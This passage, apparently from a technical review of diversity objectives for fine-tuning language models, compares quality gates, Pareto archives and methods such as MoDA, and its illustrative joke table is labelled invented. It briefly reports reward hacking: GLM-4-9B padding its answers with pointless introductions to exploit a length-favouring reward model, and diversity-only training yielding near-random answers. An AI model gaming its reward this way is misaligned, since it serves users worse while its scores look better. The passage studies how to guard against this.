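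A diversity objective can reward random text, which is extremely diverse. A model that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 15 bits of entropy per token, the highest value possible. If entropy were an objective, no other model could dominate this one, and NSGA-II would give it an infinite crowding distance and favour it as a parent. Counting different answers instead of measuring entropy does not solve the problem. In the following invented example, four adapters each answer a request for a joke 16 times, and an answer is good if its quality score is at least 0.6.

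| Answers | Average quality | Different answers | Different good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 copies of one pun | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 different jokes, some repeated | 0.70 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 copies of the pun and 8 random strings | 0.40 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 random strings | 0.00 | 16 | 0 |

A Pareto archive whose objectives are average quality and the number of different answers keeps the adapter that produces only random strings. If the second objective counts only good answers, the adapter with ten jokes dominates both adapters that produce random strings. Setting a minimum average quality would be less effective, because an adapter can offset nonsense with copies of one good answer. With a minimum of 0.4, the third adapter would pass and get credit for nine different answers, even though eight are meaningless.

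*Forty Shades of Blue* shows the same failure in real training. When diversity was the only reward, the average distance between answers reached 0.993, but accuracy with roles fell to 10.7%, compared with 71.6% for MoDA after equally long training. A reward that added quality and diversity without a gate, with a weight of 10 on diversity, gave a distance of 0.976 and an accuracy of 5.7%. Without roles, the two models' accuracy was still 61.1% and 64.5%, close to the starting model's 62.9%. An archive needs to measure quality and diversity on the same answers, because a developer who measured diversity with roles and quality without them would have missed the drop in accuracy.

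A gate still allows superficial differences. An adapter could change only the names in a story, or translate the same joke into another language, which is why MoDA needs its language penalty. Training can also exploit flaws in the quality score. GLM-4-9B, another model trained with MoDA, learned to add pointless introductions because the reward model favoured long answers. The prompts used to measure variety must also have many acceptable answers.

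The results below come from different tests, so the figures in one row cannot be compared with those in another.

| Method | Where the pressure acts | Diversity measured | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entropy weight, Slocum and colleagues | Answers | Within a model | One DPO-style run for each α | Better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures in nine of nine comparisons |
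| Inverse probability scaling, Sinha and colleagues | Answers | Within a model | GRPO plus a count of answers | Found 44–90% of valid solutions, against 10–32% for GRPO |
| MoDA, *Forty Shades of Blue* | Answers | Across roles, and within one role in a shorter run | About 96 GPU-hours for two passes through the data | Distance between answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482 |
| Tags, Springer and colleagues | Subjects of answers | Within a model | Pretraining on tagged text | Avoided 56–85% of the loss from fine-tuning |
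| Diverse ensembles, Dhar and colleagues | Differences between models | Between models, and a judge's rating of replies | 2.9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, and five models to run | Diversity rating of 5.87, against 5.05 for one large model |
| Rewarded soups | Scores | None in the HelpSteer comparison | One trained model for each reward | Average of 58.2 on HelpSteer |
| HoE, Li and colleagues | Scores | Spread in scores only | Existing specialised models plus small routers | Average of 62.1 on HelpSteer |
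| PAMA, He and Maghsudi | Balance of rewards in one model | None | One training run on one GPU | One model that balances two rewards |
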